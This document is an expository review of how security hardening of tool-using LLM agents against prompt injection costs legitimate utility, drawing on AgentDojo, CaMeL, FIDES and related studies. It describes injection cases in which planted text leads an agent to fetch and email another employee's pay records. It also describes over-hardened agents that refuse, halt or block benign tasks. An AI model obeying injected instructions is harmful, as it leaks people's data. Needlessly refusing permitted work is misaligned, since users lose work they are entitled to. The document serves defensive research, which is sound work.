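# The utility cost of security hardening in tool-using agents

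## Background: how agents are hardened and how the cost is measured

Security hardening of an AI agent means changing its prompts, code, tools or permissions so that it resists attack. Each change is called a hardening edit. The utility cost of hardening is the legitimate work the agent could do before the edits but not after. Some of that loss is deliberate, as when a company decides that its assistant should never email anyone outside the firm. Much of it is accidental, as when a rule meant to stop strangers from seeing salary records also blocks the payroll clerk.

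### Tool-using agents

*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu et al., 2026) defines an AI agent as a hybrid software system that combines AI models with ordinary program components. A large language model reads, plans and writes, and it can call functions known as tools. Some tools collect information, such as by searching or reading a file, and others change something, such as by sending an email or overwriting a database entry. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li et al., 2026) describes the agent's work as a loop. The model reads the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) and the user's request, then writes a tool call with the tool's name and arguments. The software executes the call and adds the result to the text the model reads before choosing its next step.

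One example is an assistant that answers staff requests, modelled on a human-resources application that Shukla, Bellov and colleagues (2026) built for their tests in *Data Leakage Prevention in Agentic Applications via Preemptive Hardening*. It has five agents, each handling one stage. Suppose an employee asks whether she can take the first week of March off and whether that would affect her bonus. The first agent identifies who is asking, which dates she means and what she wants to know. The second validates the request. The third retrieves her leave balance and bonus record from the personnel database. The fourth routes the request to a manager if it needs approval, and the fifth writes the reply. Whatever one agent passes to the next is called a handoff.

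The assistant is open to prompt injection because the model reads the system prompt, the user's request and everything the tools return as one text. Developers put markers between the parts, but the markers are text too. Wang and colleagues trace the weakness to the fact that an outsider's sentence can pass for an order from the user. For example, the employee might attach a document from outside the company in which someone has planted an order to look up a colleague's pay. If the retrieval agent obeys, it fetches the record, and the last agent may email it out. The route from the personnel record to the outgoing email is a sensitive data path. Shukla and colleagues built an application that leaked in much this way, because weak permission checks let injected instructions expose one employee's leave balances and bonus records to another.

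### Five kinds of hardening

Developers have five main ways to protect such an assistant, and every one of them can block an honest request.

Prompt rules take the least effort to add. The developer forbids the assistant to disclose one employee's data to another, or puts delimiters around outside text and tells the model to ignore any instructions between them. The second rule causes trouble when the user wants the assistant to follow a document. For example, an employee asks the assistant to do what a clinic's letter requires, which is for the employer to return a form, and the assistant declines. Such defenses often have little effect on either usefulness or safety. When Wang and colleagues tested delimiters and paraphrasing, the agent did about as well on ordinary tasks as an undefended one and was hardly any safer. However, *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026), which presents a system that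 keeps learning new security policies, acknowledges the risk that over-restrictive rules accumulate and the agent refuses benign requests.

Developers can also filter the messages that agents exchange, stripping names, identifiers or credentials and passing on a summary. In the staff assistant, if the filter deletes the employee number after validation, the retrieval agent cannot find the right record. Kim and colleagues point out that filtering can even weaken protection if it removes safety instructions that a later safeguard relies on.

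Narrowing tools and their arguments follows the principle of least privilege, which gives each agent only the tools and data its task needs. For example, a retrieval agent can read the database but has no email tool, an email tool accepts only company addresses, and a leave form accepts only whole days. If a contractor with an outside address asks for a half-day, the validator rejects both the address and the date. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested a simple form of narrowing on GPT-4o. The model had to choose the tools its task required before it read any outside text, and it could use no others. The attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's aim, fell to 7.5%. The method works well when the user's task only needs reading and the attacker's needs writing. It fails when the agent cannot know its tools in advance because the result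 of one call determines the next. It also does not help in the 17% of *AgentDojo* test cases where the tools for the user's task are enough to carry out the attack.

Runtime blocking stops individual actions as they happen without changing the agent's abilities. A detector may scan each tool result for injected instructions, or a policy program may check each call before it runs. Detectors can miss attacks and raise false alarms. The one that Debenedetti and colleagues tried aborted the agent whenever it suspected an injection, and its false alarms made a significant share of ordinary tasks fail. Information-flow control is a stricter variant that labels data by sensitivity or trust and blocks any action the labels forbid. Its typical failure is what Kim and colleagues call label creep. Once the routing agent has read a bonus record, everything it writes inherits the label "confidential",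 so the system holds back even a reply that says only "your leave is approved".

Defensive training is not a hardening edit in the strict sense, because it changes the model itself, but it produces the same kind of loss. *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that a user has authorised to change a password. The original model fetches a verification code through its tools and finishes the job. After defensive training, the model stops and asks the user for the code, although its instructions tell it to complete the task without further help. The paper attributes this to training that constantly pushes the model away from instructions in tool results and gives it much less practice at following the legitimate ones. It interprets the observed failures this way but does not prove the cause. Its remedy, which trains the model to behave on poisoned text as it would have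 on clean text, reduced performance on ordinary tasks less than an earlier method did.

Tool results often contain legitimate guidance, such as a configuration file, directions on a form or an error message that names the missing step. Wang and colleagues reviewed 41 published defences and found that 34 cannot support tasks in which the agent must use what it reads to decide its next step.

A developer can apply most of these edits either to every agent and tool (blanket hardening) or only where sensitive data could reach an outlet (targeted hardening). In the staff assistant, blanket hardening would restrict the agent that gathers the facts as much as the one that opens bonus records.

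### What the scores measure

Benign task success, which many papers call benign utility, is the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completes when nobody is attacking. Utility under attack is the share it completes while an attack is present. Evaluations need to report both alongside the attack success rate, and an invented example shows why. Four versions of the staff assistant each receive 100 ordinary requests, then 50 more that carry an attack.

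| Version of the assistant | Benign task success | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hardening | 90 of 100 (90%) | 28 of 50 (56%) | 20 of 50 (40%) |
| Moderate hardening | 86 of 100 (86%) | 41 of 50 (82%) | 3 of 50 (6%) |
| Severe hardening | 54 of 100 (54%) | 26 of 50 (52%) | 1 of 50 (2%) |
| Refuses everything | 0 of 100 (0%) | 0 of 50 (0%) | 0 of 50 (0%) |

Ranking the four assistants by attack success alone would put the one that refuses everything first. Dhouib and colleagues explain that a model that stops calling tools, or ends its work early, gives an attacker fewer openings and so reaches a low attack success rate "while failing". Something similar happened when Wang and colleagues tested Progent, which enforces permission rules on an agent's tool calls, with the small model GPT-4o-mini. Progent had the lowest attack success rate of any defence against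 attacks that try to switch the agent to a different tool, but the agent completed less than 30% of ordinary tasks. It also ran faster than the undefended agent because it stopped early. One small model on one set of tasks is too little evidence to judge Progent in general, but the result shows that an agent can have a low attack success rate while failing most of its tasks.

Utility under attack measures a different loss. If a detector shuts the assistant down whenever it finds a planted instruction, the attacker learns nothing, but the employee also gets no answer. Anyone who can slip a suspicious sentence into a document can then disable the assistant.

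Even together, the three scores can miss damage inside a task that looks finished. Hermon, Gupta and colleagues (2026) built a test for such damage in *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs*. In one item, the model must list the universities in a passage, but someone has inserted a question asking which state Stanford University is in. A hijacked model answers "California". A model that treats the question as data includes Stanford in its list, while one that discards the question leaves Stanford out. An attack score does not distinguish between the last two. None of the 48 combinations of model and defence scored high on both resistance and faithful handling. The most resistant avoided the hijack 99.3% of the time but avoided dropping the inserted text only 71.0% to 73.9% of the time. Dropping text is a serious fault in a translator or an editor but may matter little in an assistant that answers leave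 requests. Hermon and colleagues argue that the right balance depends on how much harm a hijack or a dropped sentence would do in each deployment.

Percentage points and relative change are easy to confuse. In the table, severe hardening lowers benign task success from 90% to 54%, a loss of 36 percentage points, or 40% in relative terms. It lowers the attack success rate from 40% to 2%, a drop of 38 points, or 95%. Advertising this as "95% fewer successful attacks for 36 points of utility" mixes the two scales and makes the trade-off look better than it is. In a real result with the model Gemma, the training method of Dhouib and colleagues cut attack success from 39.5% to 1.0%, a drop of 38.5 points, or about 97%. It lowered benign utility by 1 point, while an equally resistant earlier method lowered it by 7. Both losses are measured against the same undefended model. Without that baseline,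 a success rate can't show the effect of hardening, because agents fail some tasks anyway.

### AgentDojo

Those Gemma figures come from AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024 and many later studies also use. It simulates four settings: an office suite with email and calendar, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. The first version has 97 user tasks, 629 security cases and 70 tools. (Counting each setting's tools separately gives 74, probably because some settings share tools.) A user task might be to count the appointments on a certain day, and an attacker's goal might be to have a security code sent to an outside address. A security case pairs one user task with one attacker goal from the same setting. The office suite has 40 tasks and 6 goals, which make 240 cases. Slack has 105 cases, travel 140 and banking 144.

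The benign utility score is the share of the 97 user tasks that the agent solves with no attack present. For each task, a fixed program checks the agent's output and the state of the simulated world before and after, for example to see whether an email was sent, and returns yes or no. The check doesn't rely on a second AI model, which might be fooled by the same injection that fooled the agent. The score gives no partial credit and ignores time and money. Each task is worth about one percentage point, so a gap of a point or two between defences can come from just one or two tasks. For utility under attack, AgentDojo requires the agent to solve the user's task without causing any side effects the attacker wanted, which is slightly stricter than the plain definition.

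Scores from different years may not be comparable because AgentDojo has changed. *AgentDojo-Inspect*, a US government offshoot, fixed errors, dropped some poor tasks and added cases of mass data theft. AgentDojo's maintainers have since adopted the new cases and most of the fixes. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports a total of more than 900 pairings.

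Wang and colleagues object that AgentDojo's tasks are too self-contained, since the user's prompt already fixes what the agent must do, and that this makes defences that discard outside text look better than they are. The objection is slightly overstated, because one task asks the agent to invite a colleague to Slack using an address it must find on her website. But few tasks let outside text legitimately decide the next step, and a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, adds more of them. According to *StepGuard* (2026), AgentDyn includes helpful instructions from third parties and longer workflows. AgentDojo also gives each task to a single agent, so it cannot measure damage that passes from one agent to another.

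### Arrangements of several agents

Topology is the pattern of who passes work to whom. In a sequential pipeline, such as the staff assistant, each stage works on the output of the stage before it. In a hierarchical system, a top agent assigns and directs the other agents' work. In a flat system, the agents exchange messages as equals. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) uses these terms in roughly the same senses, but calls sequential systems "linear". *When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses "flat" to mean a chain with one extra branch that carries a worker's evidence straight to the final decision. A result about "flat" systems in one study may therefore not apply to "flat" systems in the other.

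### Where the cost might come from

There are three views of why hardened agents complete less legitimate work. The first is that developers tighten agents that never touch sensitive data, so better targeting would avoid most of the loss. The second is that protection causes losses wherever it is applied, because attacks arrive through the same channels as information and instructions the agent needs. The third is that the loss depends on what happens after a block. If the agent can ask for permission, correct its call or find another route, it loses a little time, but if it halts, it fails the whole task.

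Researchers disagree on whether sequential pipelines lose more utility than other arrangements, as one would expect if every later stage inherits an early mistake. They also disagree on whether hardening only the sensitive data paths can preserve performance on ordinary tasks and still stop as many attacks as hardening everything.

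## The view that the cost comes from edits in the wrong places

Shukla and colleagues provide the best evidence that better targeting would avoid most of the loss. They built a pipeline that finds the sensitive data paths, edits the application's source code before deployment and tests the result. When they removed the component that finds the paths, so that the edits went everywhere, benign task success fell and attack success rose in all five applications they tried.

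### Finding the paths

The analyzer, which finds the paths, starts by identifying the agents. It parses the application's Python code, lists the classes and functions, and follows the references between them to find each agent's prompt, its tools, the memory it can read and the agents it sends messages to. It recognises the conventions of CrewAI and LangGraph, two software frameworks for building multi-agent applications.

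The analyzer then grades each tool parameter as high, medium or low, based on how much an attacker can do with it. An attacker can do little with a parameter that accepts only a date, but a great deal with one that accepts free text, a web address or a command. The analyzer also marks every tool that sends content to an outside service, because such a tool can leak data. Some of these tools are less obvious than email. Shukla and colleagues gave their HR assistant a web search for finding training courses, and a search query can carry a salary figure out of the company.

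Next the analyzer looks for leakage paths. Shukla and colleagues write a path as ⟨s, v₁, …, vₖ, σ⟩, where s is a sensitive source, σ is an outlet and each v is a point that the data passes through. A language model reads the code, the prompts and the memory access, and gives each point a label λ(v). The label is a row of ones and zeros, with one position for each kind of sensitive data, such as personal details, credentials, internal instructions and proprietary logic. Labels then spread by this rule, in which ∨ means "or" and the large ⋁ runs over every point v that feeds the point v′:

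λ(v′) = λ(v′) ∨ ⋁ λ(v)

A point keeps any ones it already has and picks up those of its inputs. Suppose the bonus record carries (1, 0, 0, 0), for personal details, and the database password in the retrieval agent's settings carries (0, 1, 0, 0). The retrieval agent's output then carries (1, 1, 0, 0), and so does everything that later agents make from it. (Shukla and colleagues print the joining symbol as ⊕, which usually means "exclusive or". Two sensitive inputs of the same kind would then cancel out, which contradicts their statement that every point reachable from a sensitive source inherits its label.)

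A rule that only adds labels will mark a large part of most applications, so the analyzer also ranks what it finds. It gives each outlet a high, medium or low priority based on how severe the operation is, how exposed it is to user-controlled input, and how sensitive the reachable data is. The modifier, the component that edits the code, then works on the riskiest paths.

### The five edits, applied to the staff assistant

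The modifier can make five kinds of edit. It can rewrite prompts so that outside text arrives as marked data under a header of non-disclosure rules. It can strip context by having a language model reduce a message to what the next agent needs, while the full record stays inside. It can separate roles, so that the planning agent has no dangerous tools and the acting agent rejects any handoff field that resembles an instruction. It can set capability boundaries with a list of permitted tools, tighter argument formats, fixed destinations, and a check that redacts or blocks calls containing labelled data. Finally, it can transform outgoing requests by removing sensitive fields and summarising long ones.

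These are mostly familiar prompt rules, message filters and tool restrictions, but each edit responds to a particular finding. For example, if the analyzer finds that an agent could reveal its system prompt, the modifier adds non-disclosure rules for that agent and deletes debugging identifiers from its prompt.

The illustrative edits below show how the two approaches would handle the request from the employee who wants the first week of March off and asks whether that affects her bonus.

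| Stage | Blanket hardening | Targeted hardening |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering the request | Strips names and bans free text | No edit |
| Validating it | Accepts dates only | No edit |
| Retrieving records | Allows a fixed list of queries | Allows only the requester's own record |
| Routing for approval | Strips all personal details | Sends the manager the dates without the bonus |
| Writing the reply | Bans any mention of pay | Sends pay details only to the requester |

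The label rule produces this division because the sensitive records enter at the personnel database, so only the retrieval agent and the two agents after it can pass them on. Blanket hardening damages the request before any agent looks up a record. The gathering agent drops the employee's name, and the validator deletes her question about the bonus because it is not a date.

Real applications may not divide so cleanly. The request contains a name and dates of absence, and if the language model labels those as personal details, the gathering agent becomes a sensitive source. Every stage then lies on a path from a sensitive source, and targeted hardening edits as much as blanket hardening does. Shukla and colleagues also count system prompts as sensitive, and every agent has one. Leaving the early stages alone weakens security too, because an instruction planted in an attached document can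 reach the retrieval agent unaltered, so the limits there have to stop it.

### The testing loop

After each set of edits, a validator runs the application on legitimate requests and on attacks. A language model writes the legitimate requests, and the validator records which succeed, which the new defences block and which crash. Under a separate prompt, the model also writes four types of attack: direct requests for protected data, jailbreaks that try to get around the agent's policy, overrides that claim to replace its instructions, and stress-induced attacks that rely on urgency or high stakes. The attack generator is told which path to target and which earlier attempts worked. The validator repeats each attempt and counts it as successful if it causes even one leak.

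Failures of both kinds go back to the modifier, which edits again. In each round, the validator replays earlier successful attacks and makes four new attempts at each type of attack. The loop stops after ten rounds, or sooner if a round produces no successful attack and no broken legitimate request. A given path therefore faces at most 40 new attempts of each type.

The attack generator works from the analyzer's report, so if the analyzer overlooks a path, the generator doesn't target it and the modifier doesn't edit it. The loop also leaves some damage unrepaired. The hardened HR assistant completed only 76.9% of its benign tasks, although the loop is supposed to continue while legitimate requests fail. Either the loop used up its ten rounds, or the final requests differed from the ones in the loop.

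### Removing one component at a time

Shukla and colleagues tested the pipeline on an email responder, an HR assistant, an application that evaluates job candidates, a trip planner and a monitor for telecom networks. They built three of these and adapted the email and hiring applications from an earlier project. The models they name for these applications, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are now old. For each application they ran the full pipeline, then removed one component at a time and kept the other two. Each cell gives benign task success, then the attack figure, in percent.

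| Application | Full pipeline | Without the analyzer | Without the validator | Without the modifier (no edits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email responder | 100 / 0 | 88.0 / 22.4 | 93.5 / 3.4 | 100 / 50.3 |
| HR assistant | 76.9 / 0 | 64.2 / 29.7 | 68.4 / 2.8 | 100 / 79.7 |
| Candidate hiring | 97.1 / 0 | 81.3 / 17.6 | 90.7 / 12.1 | 100 / 38.1 |
| Trip planner | 100 / 0 | 86.4 / 36.8 | 92.3 / 5.8 | 100 / 81.9 (as printed) |
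| Network monitoring | 91.0 / 7.4 | 82.7 / 31.2 | 95.6 / 20.4 | 100 / 70.8 (as printed) |

Without the analyzer, the modifier applied every kind of edit uniformly, which is blanket hardening, and benign success fell by between 8.3 points (network monitoring) and 15.8 points (hiring). Averaged over the five applications, benign success fell 19.5 points from the unedited versions under blanket hardening and 7.0 points under the full pipeline, so targeting avoided nearly two thirds of the loss. Targeting avoided the entire loss for the email responder and the trip planner, but the HR assistant still lost 23.1 points, compared with 35.8 under blanket hardening. Shukla and colleagues attribute this to the HR assistant's sequential pipeline, although removing the analyzer lowered benign success more for hiring.

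Blanket hardening also protected less. No attack succeeded in four of the applications with the full pipeline, but 17.6% to 36.8% of attacks succeeded without the analyzer. This suggests that blanket hardening is not simply a stricter version of targeted hardening, since a stricter version should have stopped more attacks in exchange for the lost work. Shukla and colleagues explain that uniform edits miss the leakage paths specific to each application. For example, an allowlist for email addresses doesn't stop an agent from putting a salary figure in a web search.

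Removing the validator lowered benign success by 6.4 to 8.5 percentage points in four applications, since without it edits can break a workflow unnoticed. In network monitoring, removing it raised benign success from 91.0% to 95.6%. The attacks there were the hardest to stop, and the validator's extra rounds of editing cut their success rate from 20.4% to 7.4%. The most likely explanation is that those rounds also prevented some legitimate work, even though the edits were aimed at the right places.

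### How far to trust the figures

Shukla and colleagues don't state how many benign tasks they ran, so readers can't calculate error bars for the percentages. The HR assistant's score of 76.9% with the analyzer could be 10 successes out of 13, but no whole number out of 13 gives the 64.2% it scored without the analyzer, so the two scores can't both come from a single run of 13 requests. Even with 100 requests for each version, the 95% confidence interval for the HR gap of 12.7 points would run from roughly 0 to 25. It is more reassuring that all five applications did worse without the analyzer. If the analyzer made no difference, the chance of that would be 1 in 32.

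Before hardening, 0% of direct requests, 6.5% of jailbreaks, 22.2% of overrides and 51.0% of stress-induced attacks succeeded against the HR assistant. The no-edits column gives the sum of these rates, 79.7, as the attack success rate. Adding rates for four types of attack does not give an overall rate, and the total could exceed 100%. With equal numbers of each type, the true rate would be the average, about 20%. The hiring figure is also an exact sum, and the email figure is within 0.3 of one. If Shukla and colleagues calculated the other columns the same way, the 29.7 for the HR assistant without the analyzer also overstates its attack success rate. The direction of the result is the same under either method, because zero successful attacks gives a rate of zero in both.

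Two rows of the no-edits column also appear to be swapped. The rates by attack type add up to 81.9 for network monitoring and 70.8 for the trip planner, the reverse of what the ablation table shows. Elsewhere, Shukla and colleagues also give 81.9 as the starting point for network monitoring. They write that removing the validator raised attack success by "up to 20.4" points, but 20.4 is the level it reached, and the rise was 13.0 points. In a separate comparison with FIDES, a defence based on information-flow control, they give benign success for the hardened network monitor as 100% instead of 91.0%. None of these errors reverses the finding about the analyzer, but they suggest that differences of a few points are not reliable.

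The baseline is another reason for caution, because every unedited application completed 100% of its benign tasks. Debenedetti and colleagues found that undefended GPT-4o solved 69% of the benign tasks in AgentDojo. The HR and trip requests must have been easy, or Shukla and colleagues kept only requests that the original application could handle. In either case, an edit cannot raise the score, and any chance failure of a hardened agent is counted as a loss from hardening.

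The most serious doubt about this view is that the analyzer guides both where the modifier edits and what it writes. The modifier fits each rewrite to one of the analyzer's findings, so removing the analyzer spreads the edits to every agent and also makes them generic. Shukla and colleagues did not test carefully fitted edits on every agent, which would separate the two effects.

### Placement or wording

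Work on security prompts for coding agents suggests that wording alone can account for part of the difference. In *SkillShield*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) put security instructions of a fixed maximum length in the same place in an agent's system prompt and varied only how many types of attack the instructions covered. Undefended agents carried out 67.4% of the harmful execution requests. The rate fell to 43.6% with one text for all 27 types of attack, 36.2% with a text for a related group of attacks, and 14.5% with a text for the single relevant type. The broader texts had lost detail about dangerous tools, paths and commands. When Wu and colleagues joined the specific texts and cut them to the permitted length, the rate was 26.5%, compared with 36.2% for their model-written group text.

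The refusal rate also depended on how the instructions were worded. On 731 legitimate software tasks, agents with instructions built from known attack patterns refused 0.14% of the time on average. Such instructions usually name command patterns that ordinary tasks do not contain. Instructions distilled from the agents' past failures used vaguer warning signs, and one model refused 16.3% of tasks under one of these texts, compared with 0.27% under the pattern-based equivalent. Wu and colleagues counted only refusals in a single reply, so their figures leave out agents that accept a task and then fail it because of the rules.

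These agents got their security prompt whether or not the task was sensitive, and a well-worded one caused almost no refusals. If that held for whole tasks, blanket prompts would do little harm to utility, and the loss of 8 to 16 points that Shukla and colleagues found with blanket hardening would come mostly from crude edits. But software tasks rarely look like attacks, and some other requests do. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested a safety prompt on chat models without tools, using harmless questions about sensitive subjects. The prompt raised refusals from 2.3% to 13.3% for GPT-5.2 and from 4.7% to 11.7% for the smaller GPT-oss-20b. In coding agents, *CARI* (2026) paired each malicious request with a harmless one that reached the agent through the same kind of failing test. A strict policy that listed forbidden behaviour, such as reading secrets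 or sending data out, reduced both attacks and the share of harmless requests that the agent completed.

Security prompts thus reduce utility most where legitimate work resembles forbidden work, which is also where targeted hardening makes its edits. Targeting can protect the agent that gathers leave requests from this loss, but not the agent that has to read one bonus record and withhold another. This may be why the HR assistant lost so much utility even with the full pipeline.

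In *Securing Multi-Agent Systems*, a Google study, Roshan and Nagesh (2026) added about 500 tokens of security guidelines to every sub-agent of a coding assistant. The success rate of single-message attacks fell from 19.48% to 2.60%, and that of attacks spread over several messages fell from 75.00% to 46.88% (from 24 to 15 of 32 scenarios). The attackers adapted by disguising harmful requests as ordinary coding work. The study is good evidence that a short prompt on every agent reduces successful attacks, but the abstract gives no figure for legitimate tasks, with or without the guidelines. That figure matters more when attacks are disguised, because a rule strict enough to catch them is likely to block some honest coding requests too.

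### A classifier and a tool filter on AgentDojo

A second comparison avoids some of these problems because its task counts are public and the same model ran under every defence. AgentDojo's creators published the logs of their 2024 runs with GPT-4o. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026) re-scores these logs on 76 of the 97 tasks, leaving out the 21 set aside for development. Brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

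| Defence | Attack success rate | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% (37.6–53.2) | 67.1% (56.6–77.6) |
| Delimiters around tool results | 40.2% (32.4–47.1) | 69.7% (59.2–80.3) |
| User's request repeated | 25.4% (18.9–31.4) | 82.9% (73.7–90.8) |
| Classifier | 7.9% (4.8–11.4) | 42.1% (31.6–52.6) |
| Tool filter | 6.5% (4.0–9.3) | 69.7% (59.2–80.3) |

The classifier screens every tool result, while the tool filter has the model choose its tools in advance. The two stopped attacks about equally well, with heavily overlapping intervals for attack success. But the agent with the classifier solved 32 of the 76 tasks, while the agent with the filter solved 53 and the undefended agent solved 51. The filter also helped under attack, where utility was 56.1% with the filter and 51.0% with no defense. Strong protection on this benchmark was therefore possible without losing a quarter of the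 tasks, as the agent with the classifier did.

The comparison only loosely fits the view that misplaced edits cause the utility loss. The tool filter tailors its restrictions to the task, whereas targeted hardening tailors them to the sensitive data paths. The classifier does resemble blanket hardening, since it checks a calendar entry as strictly as an email from a stranger, but the utility loss may come from its poor accuracy rather than from how broadly it is applied.

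Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, separated accuracy from reach by testing 15 detectors on harmless tool results. Liu generated 339 results by replaying the correct tool calls for all 97 AgentDojo tasks, with no attacker and no language model. ProtectAI v2, which the AgentDojo paper cites for its classifier, flagged 30.1% of them. Another detector, PIGuard, gave its maximum score to a message that said only that the password had been updated. The best recent detectors flagged 0% to 0.9%.

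Small error rates matter because a single false alarm ends the task. If a detector wrongly flags a share f of harmless results, and a task produces n results, the chance of losing the task is about 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ, provided the errors are independent. AgentDojo tasks average 3.5 results. With f at 30.1% the formula gives about 71%, and Liu measured 69.1%. With f at 0.9% it gives 3.1%, which is also the measured figure. A developer can therefore cut the loss by buying a better detector (a smaller f) or by screening fewer results (a smaller n). Targeting does the second. With ProtectAI v2, screening one result per task instead of all of them would reduce the blocked tasks from about 70% to about 30%, but a detector with almost no false alarms makes the saving too small to matter. (The replay doesn't quite match the published runs. It would leave only 30 of the 97 tasks unblocked, and the 2024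 agent solved 32 of just 76, so the thresholds or the format of the results probably differed.)

A good detector still misses attacks. The Horizon-Labs detector, which has the best record on AgentDojo, caught 82.2% of the injected results when Liu set its threshold to allow 1% false alarms. Those were fixed attacks from public benchmarks, and an attacker who adapts to the detector would evade it more often.

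The tool filter did not preserve utility in a later test either. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, reran AgentDojo's defences on the banking tasks with a newer open-weight model, Gemma 4 26B. The filter cut benign utility from 79.2% to 58.3% and still let through 11.8% of attacks, while defences that only changed the prompt barely reduced utility. Banking has just 16 tasks, each run three times, so the filter's loss amounts to 10 of 48 runs. Even so, the drop is large for a defence that did not reduce the older model's utility on a broader set of tasks. It may be partly due to requests such as "pay the bill in this file", where the agent learns what it has to do only after reading the file.

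The same weakness is much more severe on AgentDyn, the newer benchmark that adds helpful third-party instructions. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested defences on AgentDyn with GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which completed 46.7% and 36.7% of the tasks without a defence. With the ProtectAI classifier, both completed 1.7%. Progent had preserved ordinary performance on AgentDojo, but on AgentDyn both models completed less than 7% of the tasks with it.

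### Leaving harmless tools alone

Shavit's test of placement is the cleanest because it kept the rules the same and changed only which tools they covered. It used a different defence, in which a language model writes a plan listing the tools the request needs before the agent reads anything. Plain code then checks every tool call against the plan. The plans were often incomplete, and a simple list of permitted tools blocked at least one call in 16.2% of benign tasks.

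Many of the blocked calls were harmless lookups. Shavit sorted AgentDojo's 69 distinct tools by hand into 44 that only read the user's own data, 24 that write or send something, and one that fetches web pages. When the audit ignored the 44 reading tools, the share of benign tasks with a blocked call fell from 16.2% to 8.8%, and the attack success rate, counted at the first call that could do harm, stayed at 9.6%. In a stricter version of the audit, which also checked arguments and the order of calls, ignoring those tools reduced the share of blocked tasks from 31.1% to 23.2%, while attack success stayed at 2.0%.

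Exempting the web tool as well brought blocked tasks in the stricter version down to 17.5%, but attack success rose from 2.0% to 5.8%. The web tool reads pages, but the address it requests can also carry data to the site's owner. This result is close to what we would expect if edits in the wrong places cause the utility loss, since removing restrictions weakened security only when the tool could send data out.

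Shavit got these results by replaying old logs, assuming that a blocked agent gives up instead of finding a workaround. The measure of harm also treats reading alone as harmless, and Shavit adopted it only after seeing that attackers often begin with a lookup. On the original measure, which counts the first malicious call of any kind, exempting the reading tools raised attack success for the simple list from 10.2% to 17.8%. It is hard to tell whether the gain carries over to current models, because in a small live trial with GPT-5.2, none of 20 attacks succeeded even against the undefended agent.

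## The view that strong protection costs utility wherever it is placed

Honest requests need Shavit's web tool, but attackers can use it too, which limits what better targeting can do. The view that some loss is inherent generalises from cases like this one. When honest tasks and attacks need the same capability, removing it stops both, so some utility is lost wherever the protection is placed.

Suppose a share h of honest tasks and a share a of attacks need the same power, such as emailing an outside address. A developer who removes the power loses about h of the honest work and stops about a of the attacks. For the agent that gathers leave requests, h is close to zero, so the two views agree that removing the power loses almost no honest work. They disagree about how often h and a are both high in the same agent. AgentDojo provides partial evidence, since in 17% of its test cases the tools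 for the user's task are also enough for the attack.

### How information-flow control works

Information-flow control is designed to avoid this choice. The agent keeps the tool but may use it only when the labels on the data allow it. The two best-known systems of this kind are CaMeL and FIDES.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduced CaMeL, which splits an agent's work between two models. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) explains the design. The planning model reads only the user's request and writes a short program that calls the tools. The quarantined model reads outside text but has no tools and can only return values. In the staff assistant, the program might take the dates from an attached letter, look up the leave balance and email the manager if enough days remain. An order hidden in the letter can at most corrupt the dates.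 It can't add a step, because the planning model wrote the program before the quarantined model read the letter.

A corrupted value can still do harm, for example if it is used as an email's recipient address. CaMeL therefore also tracks where each value came from and checks a policy before each sensitive call.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) describes FIDES, a system that gives every piece of data two labels. The integrity label is "trusted" or "untrusted". The confidentiality label is "public" or "secret", or in a finer version a list of the people who may read the data. When the model combines two pieces of data, the result takes the stricter label of each kind, so it is untrusted if either piece is untrusted, and only people on both lists may read it.

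Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), a group that overlaps with the FIDES team, say in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that two policies cover most cases. Under the trusted-action policy, a tool with real consequences may run only if everything the model had read when it decided to call the tool was trusted. Under the permitted-flow policy, a tool may send data out only if every recipient is allowed to read it. A call that sends data needs to satisfy only one of the two policies.

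If the staff assistant has read the outside letter, its context is untrusted and the trusted-action policy fails. It can then send a message only to people who may read all the data used to write it. The employee and the payroll office may read the bonus record, and the employee, her manager and the payroll office may read the leave dates. The assistant can therefore send a message built from both to the employee but not to her manager. The same rule causes label creep. Once the model has read the bonus record, FIDES blocks even an approval request that contains only dates.

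FIDES reduces the problem by hiding data from the planning model. When a tool result would make the context's label stricter, the software stores the result in a variable and shows the model only its name. The model can pass that name to another tool, and the software fills in the value. It can also ask a quarantined model a question about the data, which that model must answer in a fixed format such as a number or a yes or no. If neither is enough, the planning model can open the variable, but then its context takes on the stricter label for the rest of the task. CaMeL lacks this last option because its plan can't change in response to what the tools return. Microsoft (2026) has since added FIDES to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, as an experimental feature.

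### A task that a correct policy blocks

Kolluri and colleagues give the example of a harmless email that lists ten things to do. Suppose the employee asks the staff assistant to work through it. FIDES stores the email's text in a variable labelled untrusted, because anyone can send an email. The assistant has to read the items to choose its tools, so it opens the variable, and its context becomes untrusted. The first item is to book a meeting room. Booking changes the calendar, so the tool requires a trusted context, and FIDES blocks the call. It blocks the other nine for the same reason.

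The policy has worked as intended. If a stranger had sent a similar email telling the assistant to cancel all of a colleague's bookings, the data would have had the same label and the assistant would have called the same calendar tool. A rule based only on labels and tool names has to allow both emails or block both. To tell them apart, the system would have to ask the employee or judge the content, which brings back the errors of detectors. A developer could label the manager's emails as trusted, but then anyone who got into the manager's account could command the assistant.

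Costa and colleagues define the class of tasks where this happens. Let ⟦t⟧(d) be the set of all sequences of tool calls and final answers that solve task t when the stored data is d. The task is data-independent if at least one sequence solves it whatever the data:

⋂ ⟦t⟧(d) ≠ ∅, taken over every possible d

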